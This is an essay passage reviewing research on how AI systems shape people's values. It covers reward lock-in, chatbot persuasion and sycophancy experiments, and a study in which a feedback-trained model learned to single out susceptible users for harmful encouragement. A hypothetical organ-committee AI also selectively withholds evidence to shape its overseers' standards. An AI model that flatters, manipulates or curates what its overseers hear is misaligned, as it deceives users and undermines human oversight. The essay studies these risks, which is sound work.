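Scoring everything by Bob's initial values would protect him only if he starts out ordinary. If he starts out as a conspiracist, the AI will keep showing him the videos and, if he recovers, convert him back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again every year might not help, since a conspiracist Bob would say he wants to stay one. Similarly, an AI that used the organ committee's first votes as its permanent guide would have a reason to stop the members from coming to care about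 waiting time.

An AI that judges its actions by a person's initial values may still change those values. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet. An AI that follows this wish will push him into poetry, and living as a poet will make him hate being one. The plan succeeds by his original values, although he now scores every step at −10.

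Shortening the AI's planning horizon is another partial remedy. It can make slow forms of influence impossible or not worth the initial loss, but it can also make the AI overlook long-term harm. For example, clickbait gets more clicks today but makes users distrust the site later. An AI that looks only one step ahead will choose it, whereas one that looks further ahead may not.

### Eight notions of alignment

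Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose evaluation should count.

| Notion | What the AI tries to satisfy | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's values at each moment | It pays to convert Bob |
| Final reward | The person's values at the end, applied to everything before | Earlier objections count for nothing, so converting Bob pays even over one step |
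| Initial reward | The person's values at the start | Lock-in, and Derek still becomes a poet |
| Natural shifts reward | The values the person would have had at each moment without the AI | The AI can't help people improve on those values, and Derek still becomes a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current values, on condition that they develop as they would have without the AI | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
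| Myopic reward | Current values, looking one step ahead | Clickbait, and a less capable AI |
| Privileged reward | One set of values that the designers consider correct | The designers have to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Every set of values the person could come to have | Often only inaction satisfies them all |

Carroll and colleagues say that training on human ratings is closest to final reward, because raters usually judge an answer after reading it. If the answer has flattered or misled them, their rating will reflect that influence.

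Their own proposal, ParetoUD, requires unambiguous desirability (UD), meaning that every version of the person must consider the AI's policy at least as good as having it do nothing. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. This allows some influence. In Bob's case, ordinary Bob objects to any conspiracy videos, so the AI does nothing.

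Carroll and colleagues found that each notion either permits influence people may not want or is too cautious to be of much use. They rated how acceptable the behaviour each notion produced was in five small examples. Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD never produced behaviour they marked as undesirable, but the first led to the default action in all five examples and the second in four.

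These examples show that each notion can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice, and someone may yet think of a ninth that does better. An example from Carroll and colleagues gives a deeper reason to doubt that any formula could work everywhere. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer could nudge her to exercise, which she would hate now but appreciate once she had started. Her scores are the same as Bob's, with nudges in place of conspiracy videos. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but a rule that uses only the scores must treat them alike. To distinguish the two cases, the designers would have to add a judgement about which changes are good for people. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly found that inferring anyone's values requires a normative assumption.

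The two cautious notions also depend on knowing what would happen if the AI did nothing, which is often unclear. A hospital report has to list patients in some order and print waiting times in some type size. If every layout influences the committee a little, there may be no neutral layout to compare the others with.

### Later work

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that designers should manage AI's influence on preferences instead of trying to eliminate it. They reason that people form their preferences partly by interacting with tools and institutions, so AI will inevitably affect those preferences. They divide preferences into four layers (short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values) and want designers to regulate how an AI affects all four over time. The July 2026 version of the paper builds directly on the DR-MDP and describes influence on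 preferences as "neither bad nor avoidable".

The added layers are useful because a single θ can't distinguish an AI that makes Bob hungry from one that changes his idea of a good life. But Kanwal and Tran also want people's values to develop in ways those people would endorse on reflection, and somebody still has to decide what counts as reflection.

*HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether a model can notice that a user's preferences have changed. It simulates users whose preferences change after events in their lives, and the model must use only the conversation history to identify responses that fit the current preference. Because the test treats the latest preference as the correct one, a high score would show that a model can track changes in Bob's preferences, but not whether it should have helped to cause them.

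People can also influence the AI. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a user who decides rationally whether to open a recommended item but impulsively how long to spend on it. The algorithm learns from her engagement, so she may have to pass up something tempting now to get better recommendations later. The paper analyses how far ahead she would need to think to make the algorithm serve her interests. Steering an AI this way would be harder if it changed her interests, because she might no longer see anything to resist.

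### Incentives that nobody intended

The designers of Bob's AI would get conspiracy theorists if they asked for the highest total satisfaction over three or more steps, even if they neither wanted nor foresaw that result. Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that best achieves it changes how the person's evaluations develop, compared with doing nothing. This definition is deliberately broad and includes side effects. It would cover an AI whose only goal was to behave as randomly as possible, if its random behaviour happened to change people's values. Other researchers would call that an accident rather than an incentive, which seems closer to how people ordinarily use the word "incentive", but the effect on people would be the same.

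The AI doesn't need much foresight either. Suppose a hospital's system tries different report layouts and keeps those that lead to more approvals over the following year. If some layouts gradually bring the committee's standard closer to the system's rankings, trial and error will tend to select them, even if nothing in the system represents that standard or predicts how it will change. The tidy page layout could shape the standard only by accident, whereas this process would favour layouts that shape it.

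Whether real systems act on such incentives is an empirical question that depends on how long their horizons are, whether training ever reaches a policy that changes people, and how easily people's standards change. Carroll and colleagues made up Bob's scores to illustrate a possibility. Only experiments with real people can show how much an AI changes their judgements.

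## Evidence that AI changes people's value judgements

Two experiments from 2023 suggested that a language model can change people's judgements within minutes. Sebastian Krügel and colleagues showed participants ChatGPT's advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five, and the participants' judgements moved towards the advice. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had people write about social media with an AI assistant that favoured one side of the debate, and the writers' own opinions shifted towards that side.

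Krügel's team measured verdicts on a single case, and Jakesch's team measured opinions on an issue. Either can change while the standard behind it stays the same. For example, a committee member might care only about life years. If an AI convinces her that patients who have waited longer will live longer with a new organ, she may start to favour those patients, and even support a policy of favouring them.

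### Verdicts on single cases

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs badly. After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the acts, the chatbot covertly tried to lower any rating above 5 and raise any rating below 5. For the other four, it chatted about neutral topics, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Participants then rated the act again, and 47 of them rated the acts a third time about two weeks later.

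| Average rating of immorality | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, which makes its lasting effect hard to measure. Extreme ratings are partly due to chance, so they tend to be less extreme the next time anyway. This tendency doesn't explain the immediate change, since high and low ratings barely moved when the five-minute chat was neutral. But high ratings in the neutral condition also fell over the next two weeks, so the lasting effect of the lenient arguments is probably smaller than it appears in the table.

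The neutral chats also gave participants no chance to think about the act. Five minutes of discussion with an impartial partner might have softened some extreme ratings too. The scenarios left out a lot, and the chatbot was instructed to bring up things like the pressure someone was under or whether the harm was reversible, so participants may have judged a slightly different story by the same standard. Their views about how severely to punish the acts changed much less consistently.

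A flattering AI can also influence how people judge their own actions. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a version of GPT-4o that endorsed what they had done or one that did not. On 7-point scales, people who talked to the endorsing version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right than the others did, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

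These differences may overstate the effect of flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025 preprint) instructed the second version to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The study had no comparison group that didn't talk to an AI, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from praise and how much from criticism. The researchers also measured everything straight after the chat, and recorded how willing people were to apologise, not whether they did.

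In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a written conflict and read a single reply. The effects were larger, at about 2.1 and 1.6 points on the question of who was right. In one of these experiments, the researchers told some readers that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI, which made no significant difference. So flattery doesn't seem to affect people more when it comes from an AI, but it may be easier to get from one, since the 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did.

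The "dependence" in the title refers to what participants said they would do. In the live chats, participants who received endorsement rated the AI's answers 9 percent higher and said they were 13 percent more likely to use it again for similar questions, but nobody checked whether they did.

A person could leave a chat with a flattering AI still believing that people who hurt their friends should apologise, but no longer believing that she had hurt hers. Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering AI mentioned the other person and their perspective less often, which fits this explanation. Flattery also doesn't push people in a consistent direction. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark in which, in 48 percent of cases, models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. An AI that tells both people in a quarrel that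 they are right may entrench the quarrel, but it doesn't move them towards a shared new standard.

### Opinions on political issues

The largest experiments on AI persuasion concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Different versions of GPT-4o shifted opinions by about 9 to 12 points compared with people who had no such conversation. A chat with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written.

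Only 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later, so a shift of 10 points would have shrunk to about 4. That is still a lot for a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average, but outside an experiment people would also hear opposing arguments.

The results also suggest that the AI persuaded people mainly by giving them information. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when researchers simply told it to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to appeal to people's moral values, or to ask sympathetically about their experiences, worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive. Giving the model personal details about the participant added less than half a point on average. This looks more like ordinary argument than like exploiting each person's weaknesses, and it gives little reason to think that the participants'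 standards changed.

But the information was not always true. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A voter who accepts a false statistic still judges by the same standard, but she has been misled about what that standard supports.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions, and found that the AI was more persuasive. This weakens another sceptical argument, that AI is no more persuasive than people, which was stronger a few years ago. The comparison covers only written conversation, so a trusted friend speaking in person might still be more persuasive.

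### Moral leanings across many cases

The experiment in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring standards. It used two chatbots built from GPT-4o. One argued from deontological principles, which forbid certain acts whatever the benefits, and the other from utilitarian principles, which favour whatever produces the most well-being overall. The 124 participants first judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again.

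The researchers estimated each person's moral leanings with a method called process dissociation. In 10 of the dilemmas, a harmful act leads to a better outcome overall, so the utilitarian and deontological principles conflict. In the other 10, a similar act does too little good to justify the harm, so it is wrong under both principles. The utilitarian score U is the share of harmful acts a person rejects when the principles agree, minus the share she rejects when the principles conflict. The deontological score D is the share she rejects when the principles conflict, divided by 1 − U. For example, if she rejects 9 out of 10 acts when the principles agree and 5 out of 10 when they conflict, U = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and D = 0.5 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.83.

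Each chatbot raised the score that matched its own principles and left the other score about the same. Just after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the deontological score and 0.98 on the utilitarian one. Two weeks later, the differences had shrunk by roughly 40 and 25 percent, to 0.53 and 0.73, though Lyu and colleagues call the decay slight.

A pattern across 20 dilemmas is better evidence of a person's standard than a single verdict. However, participants had discussed all 20 with the chatbot and saw the same ones each time. Only testing them on new dilemmas could show whether they had adopted a principle or remembered 20 separate conclusions.

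In a second experiment, with 274 Americans and a control group that used no AI, participants finished the dilemmas and then rated 11 policies that the chatbots had not been set up to discuss, including compulsory organ donation and legal euthanasia. The researchers estimated that the deontological chatbot reduced support for 10 of the policies by strengthening people's deontological leanings, and made people less likely to vote for any of the 11. The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect, perhaps because people who care about consequences can still disagree about what they will be.

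This is the best evidence so far that an AI can change something more general than a verdict, but it is indirect. People were randomly assigned to chatbots, but the strength of their leanings afterwards was not random, so the link from leanings to policies is only a correlation. Someone who has just heard 20 arguments against doing harm may also be wary of approving anything for a while. People answered the policy questions straight away, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until an election. The first experiment included a delay but no new cases, so neither experiment tested new cases after a delay.

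### Conversations outside experiments

In all of these studies, the researchers told the AI which view to favour. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead examined 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the researchers work. Another AI model flagged conversations in which users might be handing over their judgement to Claude. It rated a case as moderate if Claude became the judge of right and wrong, for example by telling a user whether she was a good person. In a severe case, the user might say that she trusted only Claude's ethical guidance.

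Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations were severe cases of this kind. At those rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 10,000 to 100,000 severe cases among them. In the moderate and severe cases, the AI most often judged someone's character, for example by calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". Users nearly always asked for these judgements and rarely disputed them.

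Sharma and colleagues found no clear case of a user ending up with a value judgement that wasn't their own. They did find users who had acted on false beliefs that the AI had confirmed, and others who regretted sending messages it had written. But their method relied on signs such as regret within the same conversation. Someone whose values had changed would probably not regret it, and someone who realised a year later would be unlikely to return to the conversation and say so. So the study shows how often people put themselves in a position where an AI could influence their values, but not how often it did influence them.

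Users gave the flagged conversations a thumbs-up more often than usual. Training a model on such ratings may reward it for influencing people, as the formal models of Bob and his conspiracy videos suggest. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from hints in their background. It encouraged those users and gave everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often missed the problem, and using another AI to filter the training data sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

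The simulated users were language models playing a part, and the researchers had another model write the hints that identified the susceptible ones. The thumbs-up data and the flattery experiments have since shown that real people reward some of this behaviour, but not that a model in public use has learned to target susceptible people. Support is mixed even for the simpler claim that training on human feedback makes models flatter people. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* attributes some of the disagreement to measurement, because a model that changes its answer under pressure may be deferring to the user or may have been uncertain from the start.

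### Effects on whole populations

Small effects could add up if millions of people talk to the same few models and the models then learn from those people. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that this feedback loop will reduce the variety of people's beliefs and values and eventually entrench false beliefs.

Their mathematical model has one AI and a group of people who are all trying to estimate some quantity. Each person collects evidence and tells the AI what she believes. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result, which she treats as independent confirmation. But her own opinion is already in it, so she counts that opinion twice, and the AI then learns from her inflated confidence. Let λ₁ be how much the AI trusts each person and λ₂ how much each person trusts the AI, where 0 means ignoring the other's belief and 1 means trusting it as much as one's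 own. With n people, the group settles on a false belief if

n × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

For 100 people and trust of 0.2 in both directions, the result is 4, so the group locks in an error. If trust is 0.05 in both directions, the result is 0.25 and the group finds the truth. Above the threshold, the confidence people gain from each other grows faster than the evidence they collect, so the group never corrects its early mistakes.

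The result depends on people not realising that the AI has learned from them. It also concerns a quantity with a true value, so it applies more directly to beliefs about facts than to standards. In a simulation of political and social opinions, 100 AI agents that kept consulting an AI authority converged near one extreme on all four topics. But the agents had no other source of information, and language models may defer to an authority more readily than people do.

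Qiu and colleagues analysed about 840,000 conversations that users had with ChatGPT models on a public website over a year. They measured the variety in users' messages that touched on morality, politics or religion. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of three model updates. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, variety declined in all six versions of the analysis, but the decline was statistically significant in only two.

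Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence, which seems right because an update can change what people use a model for. The analysis also measured what people wrote about rather than what they valued. For example, someone might ask about abortion every week while changing her mind about it.

Two other papers model different routes to a similar result. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), an assistant closely matches a user's past preferences, so she trusts it and uses it more. Its growing influence then holds her to her earlier values. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models an AI that edits the messages people send each other. A slight bias in the editing grows as opinions circulate.

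Some experiments point the other way. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites one in which stories rewritten by groups of AI models became less varied, while mixed groups of people and AI balanced variety and creativity better. It also cites preliminary evidence that opinions end up less polarised in mixed networks. This result is harder to interpret, because polarisation also falls when everyone converges on the same view.

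### Predicting a revision and then causing it

None of these studies had an AI forecast how a person would revise her standards and then steer the revision. The closest was part of the political experiments, in which Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a model to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This made freely available models 2.3 points more persuasive, and commercial models about 0.6 points more persuasive on average.

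This system used prediction to steer people's opinions, with a small effect. But the researchers had already chosen the opinion they wanted people to adopt, and the system only had to predict which of a dozen replies would do most to move a person towards it over the next few minutes. It didn't have to foresee a consideration that the person had never thought about, or predict how her views would change without its influence. The chatbots that changed people's moral judgements needed even less prediction, since they just argued for the position in their instructions.

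The evidence is also short-term. The longest follow-up was one month, for political opinions, and the moral experiments stopped after about two weeks. *The social consequences of AI delegation* notes that most research on delegating decisions to AI covers what people intend to do or say they do, and that hardly anyone has studied how repeated delegation affects their ability to think for themselves.

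The participants were mostly volunteers, paid online workers and ordinary chatbot users, and nobody had asked them to check an AI's work. An organ committee that reads an AI's reports every week for years would have far more exposure than these participants, but its members would also have medical training, colleagues who disagree with them and a reason to look for mistakes. We don't yet know whether the greater exposure would matter more than the other differences.

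## Which changes in values count as capture

If researchers found that years of AI reports had changed the committee's standards, that alone wouldn't show that anything had gone wrong. Parents, medical school, newspapers and advertising have already shaped the members' standards, and the members chose few of these influences. A sceptic could say that an AI adviser is just another such influence.

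*AI and My Values* (2026), which interviewed people about how well a chatbot understood their values, responds that even manipulative people act from motives humans evolved to detect, such as status, affection and money. An AI, it argues, can seem human enough to win someone's trust while risking nothing in the exchange. This argument has some merit, but an advertising agency also risks little in its dealings with any one viewer, and a company that sells AI has the familiar motive of making money.

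The writer C. S. Lewis gave a different answer in *The Abolition of Man*, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses in a January 2024 essay. Lewis imagined "conditioners" with the scientific power to decide the values of every later generation. Teachers had always shaped children, but they passed on a morality that also bound the teachers, like grown birds teaching young ones to fly. The conditioners would treat people more as a poultry-keeper treats chickens, for purposes the chickens know nothing about. Carlsmith thinks this argument proves too much, because if no objective morality exists, it makes every parent a poultry-keeper. Parents can't avoid this by influencing children only in ways the children would endorse, because a small child has no settled view to base an endorsement on. Carlsmith thinks this is partly true of adults too.

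The sceptic is right that shaping someone's values isn't wrong in itself, but some ways of doing it may be worse than others. Carlsmith is open to thought experiments that aim to change people's moral views, but not to anyone adjusting their neurons for the same purpose. The organ committee also has a special reason to worry about its AI. The AI submits rankings for the members' approval, so if it shapes their standards, it also shapes how they will judge it. Their parents and teachers influenced their values too, but never submitted rankings for them to approve.

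A full answer to the sceptic needs a test that separates acceptable changes in values from unacceptable ones without assuming that present values are right. A test that rejected every departure from present values would have classed turning against slavery as unacceptable in a slave-owning society. The test could instead accept any change towards the correct values, but applying it would require knowing what those values were.

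### The value change problem

The researcher Nora Ammann proposed judging a change in values by how it comes about instead of where it leads. She presented the argument at a 2023 workshop as *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* and developed it in a series of essays, *The Value Change Problem*. She claims that human values are malleable, that only some changes to them are legitimate, and that AI is increasingly able to affect them. She concludes that developers must make sure AI neither causes illegitimate changes nor prevents legitimate ones.

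In her examples, three people come to love jazz. Daniel is bored at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening to jazz until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley becomes obsessed after watching jazz videos that a recommendation algorithm keeps suggesting. All three end up with the same harmless taste, so any objection to Elsa's change must be about how it happened.

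Ammann judges a change in values by how far people direct it themselves and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up at any time, while the cult took that ability from Elsa. Finley's case is mixed because nobody forced Finley to watch the videos, but the platform may have exploited a tendency to watch compulsively. Ammann calls this account a starting point and wants to test it on harder cases such as parenting and education.

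AI could cause illegitimate changes without malice. In *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, Ammann imagines an assistant that has to guess what its user wants. It can improve its guesses by learning her tastes or by narrowing them. If she starts ordering a burger and fries every time, it will always guess right.

AI could also prevent changes in values that people would otherwise have made themselves. Ammann uses the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse, in which people express a value as a number, attend to what the number measures and stop noticing the rest. Someone reading job applications may realise halfway through that the firm should be looking for something else. If an AI ranks the applicants by the firm's existing criteria, the staff have fewer chances to realise this. An organ committee that saw only a number of life years for each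 patient might never start to consider how long patients had waited.

One commenter, who had studied recommender systems, replied that AI won't necessarily make people more predictable. Most recommenders are designed only to get the next click, and clickbait can get it while making users' later behaviour harder to predict. The commenter also thought Ammann's account focused too much on profit-seeking firms. A company that wanted only to serve its users would still have to specify which changes in their values were allowed, and if it made a mistake, its AI could learn to cause the wrong ones. Ammann largely agreed, and said the pressure towards predictability comes partly from the economic setting in which firms use these systems.

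Another commenter rejected the premise that values should change at all, arguing that people don't want their deepest values to change and that apparent changes in values are really changes of mind about how to serve them. Perhaps the committee always cared about fairness and only later saw that fairness requires counting time on the list. This explanation fits Daniel and jazz less well. Even if it is always true, an AI could still mislead people about what their deepest values require.

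A third commenter compared some good changes to crossing a hanging bridge, where stopping in the middle is dangerous. The commenter suggested that if people would endorse a change both now and after long reflection, it may not matter that they can't turn back halfway. Ammann saw the appeal, but doubted that ideal reflection always leads a person to one answer, or that anyone could know that answer. She accepts that her standard will sometimes forbid good changes. For example, it would normally forbid pressing a magic button that turned everyone against war.

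### Three members of the committee

The organ committee is a harder case than jazz because its members should be open to persuasion. Suppose Omar, Petra and Sofia all care only about life years, and the same AI advises each of them.

The AI argues to Omar that under the present rule, healthier newcomers can keep overtaking a patient until she dies, and that nobody would accept this rule if they didn't know which patient they would be. Omar checks the argument for flaws, discusses it with colleagues, finds it sound and starts to count waiting time.

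The AI shows Petra twelve true stories of patients who died after years on the transplant waiting list. It picked them from a file that also contains twelve stories of young patients who died because the organ went to someone who had waited longer. Petra never sees those, and she starts to count waiting time too when she judges who should get an organ.

The AI correctly predicts that Omar's argument would convince Sofia and leaves the argument out of her reports, so she still cares only about life years.

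Omar and Petra now have the same standard, and Sofia has kept her old one, so we can't tell from their standards alone which of them the AI has wronged. The table applies five possible tests.

| Test | Omar | Petra | Sofia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves of their own standard a year later | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Consented beforehand | To hearing arguments | Perhaps, to seeing cases | Not to missing arguments |
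| Standard responds to reasons | Yes | To those the AI picked | To those the AI let through |
| AI was open about its influence | Yes | No | No |
| Can reverse the change | Yes | In theory | Nothing to reverse |

Later approval is the weakest test, since everyone passes it. Petra approves of her new standard because she now judges by it, just as Elsa would say that she loves jazz. In *As Judged by Themselves* (2025), L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein examine a related test, which is whether a law or policy makes people better off by their own lights. They point out that this test gives no single answer for life-changing choices, because people might be happy either way. Asking Petra again after showing her the whole file would be more informative. If she then changed her mind, her earlier approval depended on not knowing how she had come to her view.

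Asking for consent in advance avoids this circularity. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish permissible change from manipulation in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, and stress that people have preferences about how their own preferences change. The committee might welcome arguments from the AI, for example, but not flattery. But the members can only consent in general terms. Omar couldn't have given fully informed consent to this particular change, because once he understood the argument he accepted it. General consent might also cover what happened to Petra, if the members had agreed to read relevant cases.

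People can also consent to each small change in their values and end up with values they would never have agreed to adopt. One of Ammann's readers imagined offering Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would make him 1 percent more like a mass murderer. If he took the first pill, he would mind taking a second a little less.

A better test is whether the person responds to reasons. If the argument had contained a mistake, Omar would probably have rejected it, and if a colleague finds one next year, he may return to his old view. Petra responded to reasons too, since the deaths were real. But the AI could have used the other twelve stories to strengthen her old view, so her standard depends more on the AI's selection than on the hospital's records. The test should therefore cover how the AI chose the material as well as how the person responded to it. Sofia's case then fails the test too,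 because the AI controls what she hears, even though she is willing to listen.

But no adviser can show people every argument, and some persuasive arguments are bad. If the AI had withheld a clever fallacy, it would have helped Sofia. To distinguish that case from what the AI did, someone has to judge whether the withheld argument is sound, which brings back some of the standards the test was meant to avoid. People may at least agree more about what makes an argument bad than about who should get an organ. The test also doesn't apply to every change. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that when values change through drift or transformation, rather than learning or reasoning, the new values are in no sense more rational than the old ones.

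Openness would help Petra most. If the AI told her that it had picked the stories to persuade her, she would probably ask to see the rest. It can't be open with Sofia in the same way, because telling her which argument it left out would mean giving her the argument. Nobody can disclose an influence they don't know about, such as the effect of printing waiting times in large type.

All three members are free to change their minds, but only Omar is likely to hear anything that might lead him to do so, and the freedom to reverse a change is of little use to people who never see a reason to reverse it.

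*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) combines several of these tests and argues that the requirements should become stricter as a system gains more influence over people's preferences. An AI whose reports are most of what a committee reads would then have to meet stricter conditions than a chatbot that someone consults once. The paper also recommends independent measures of people's well-being. Combining the tests seems sensible, since each catches something that others miss.

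Such tests are hard to apply to real conversations. When Sharma and colleagues had an AI model look for distorted value judgements in conversations with Claude, they told it to exclude genuine learning, corrections of factual mistakes and cases where Claude had helped users express values they already held. Those rules would rightly exclude Omar's conversation. They might well exclude Petra's too, because she believes she has learned something and regrets nothing. The model would find nothing in Sofia's, because the argument never came up.

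An illegitimate change also isn't necessarily capture, since Petra could still reject the AI's next ranking. But Omar could move towards capture through a series of sound arguments if they all came from the AI and it passed on only those that supported its rankings. Capture depends mainly on how far the system under review controls which reasons its overseers encounter. Withholding a single argument isn't capture, but if the AI withheld everything that might turn Sofia against its rankings, it could capture her without changing her values.

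### Aligning AI with future values

Some researchers have suggested that AI should follow the values people are likely to hold later, instead of those they hold now. For example, if most people would count waiting time in organ allocation after thinking about it for long enough, an AI could start counting it today.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *ProgressGym* that AI trained on present preferences will learn today's moral mistakes and reinforce them in its users. An AI trained this way in a slave-owning society might have helped keep slavery acceptable. Ghenis adds that people's current preferences reflect scarcity, time pressure and poor information, and wants to forecast what they would value without these constraints. As a rough guide, Ghenis compares income groups in the General Social Survey, where 67 percent of the richest quarter and 43 percent of the poorest accept same-sex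 relations. But Ghenis grants that this doesn't show that higher incomes change people's values.

To test the idea, Qiu and colleagues trained language models on texts from each century from the 13th to the 21st and used them as stand-ins for people of the time. An AI then learned from the stand-ins' preferences, one century after another. Some methods copied the latest preferences. Others extended the trend, so if support for a view rose from 40 percent in one century to 50 percent in the next, the target might be 60 percent.

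In the test of anticipating later values, a method that only copied scored highest, with 31.7 out of 45, and the best forecasting method scored 31.3. Forecasting did help with one of the two training techniques. The researchers call all their results exploratory because they have not yet analysed the intermediate steps of each method. They also caution that the stand-ins seemed to reflect historical trends only to a limited extent.

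A deeper problem is that the scoring counts an AI as making progress when its values are closer to those of later centuries. If a cruel ideology took over in the next century, an AI that had anticipated it would score well. Popper used the term moral futurism for treating whatever will prevail as right, and thought it no different in principle from treating whatever prevails now as right. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that historical data may only amplify moral concepts people already have, and suggest that AI could help develop new ones through moral philosophy.

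A forecast that the committee's values will improve, even if correct, isn't a decision by the committee, just as a forecast of its vote isn't a vote. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that an important decision in a democracy, even a correct one, is legitimate only if people can challenge it through recognised procedures. Ghenis would prohibit using forecasts to override people's stated preferences without a democratic mandate, and accepts that choosing the conditions for a forecast, such as abundance and free debate, is a political decision.

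Acting on a forecast can make it come true, just as publishing it can. Suppose the AI wrongly predicted that the committee would come to take waiting time into account, and ranked patients accordingly. The members might get used to its rankings and start to take waiting time into account, which would hide the mistake. When GPT-4o wrongly predicted that acceptance of same-sex relations would keep rising, Ghenis could detect the error because the forecast had not influenced the survey answers. *Performative Paternalism* considers four strategies for avoiding the harms of predictions that influence people's values, and finds that none is enough on its own.

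It would be less worrying if the AI used the forecast only to advise the committee. The AI could tell all the members that other committees tend to start counting waiting time, and give them the argument that persuaded Omar. The forecast might still sway some of them, but they could examine the argument and reject it.

### Standards that are too narrow

People's current standards may be too narrow to guide an AI, even though sticking to them would avoid the problems with forecasts. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer illustrates this in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* with imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants. In the first, humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. When a disease destroys the colonies, the humans carry on with their tasks, because the ants have no concept of infection and nothing has led the humans to study it.

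In later memoirs, the humans do identify a deadly fungus, but limits meant to keep them under control stop them from dealing with it. In one, they are only allowed to give the ants information, and they can't explain infection to an ant. In another, they are only allowed to take actions that ants can recognise. They lead infected ants away but can't use an antifungal, and the colonies still collapse.

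Giving the humans more freedom doesn't solve the problem. In one memoir, the humans get so much satisfaction from killing anteaters that they breed the animals on vast farms and release them beside the colonies. In another, the ants' environment is sacred, so the humans may not change it. They fill other planets with laboratories to protect it, although the ants might have liked to live on those planets in slightly different hills.

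The last memoir resembles the proposal to follow forecast values. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Council members disagree about the decision, and asking the ants would be pointless. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because an ant that could understand it would have to be a very different creature.

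Conitzer adds that if there are objective moral facts, people might feel more comfortable leaving such decisions to a superintelligent AI that could discover them. But they would have to accept whatever it found. Conitzer asks whether people would go along with letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with lizards if that turned out to be right.

The analogy with ants depends on AI understanding important things that people could never learn. Conitzer finds it fairly plausible that language, culture and help from AI will keep extending human understanding, but sees no reason to be confident that it can reach everything important. Most hospital decisions probably don't depend on things people could never learn. The organ committee understood why waiting time might matter, so an AI could explain a new consideration and let the members decide whether to adopt it. This would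 take time, and if the old standard was a bad one, some patients might die while the members decided.

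## Whether oversight survives when AI can predict the overseers

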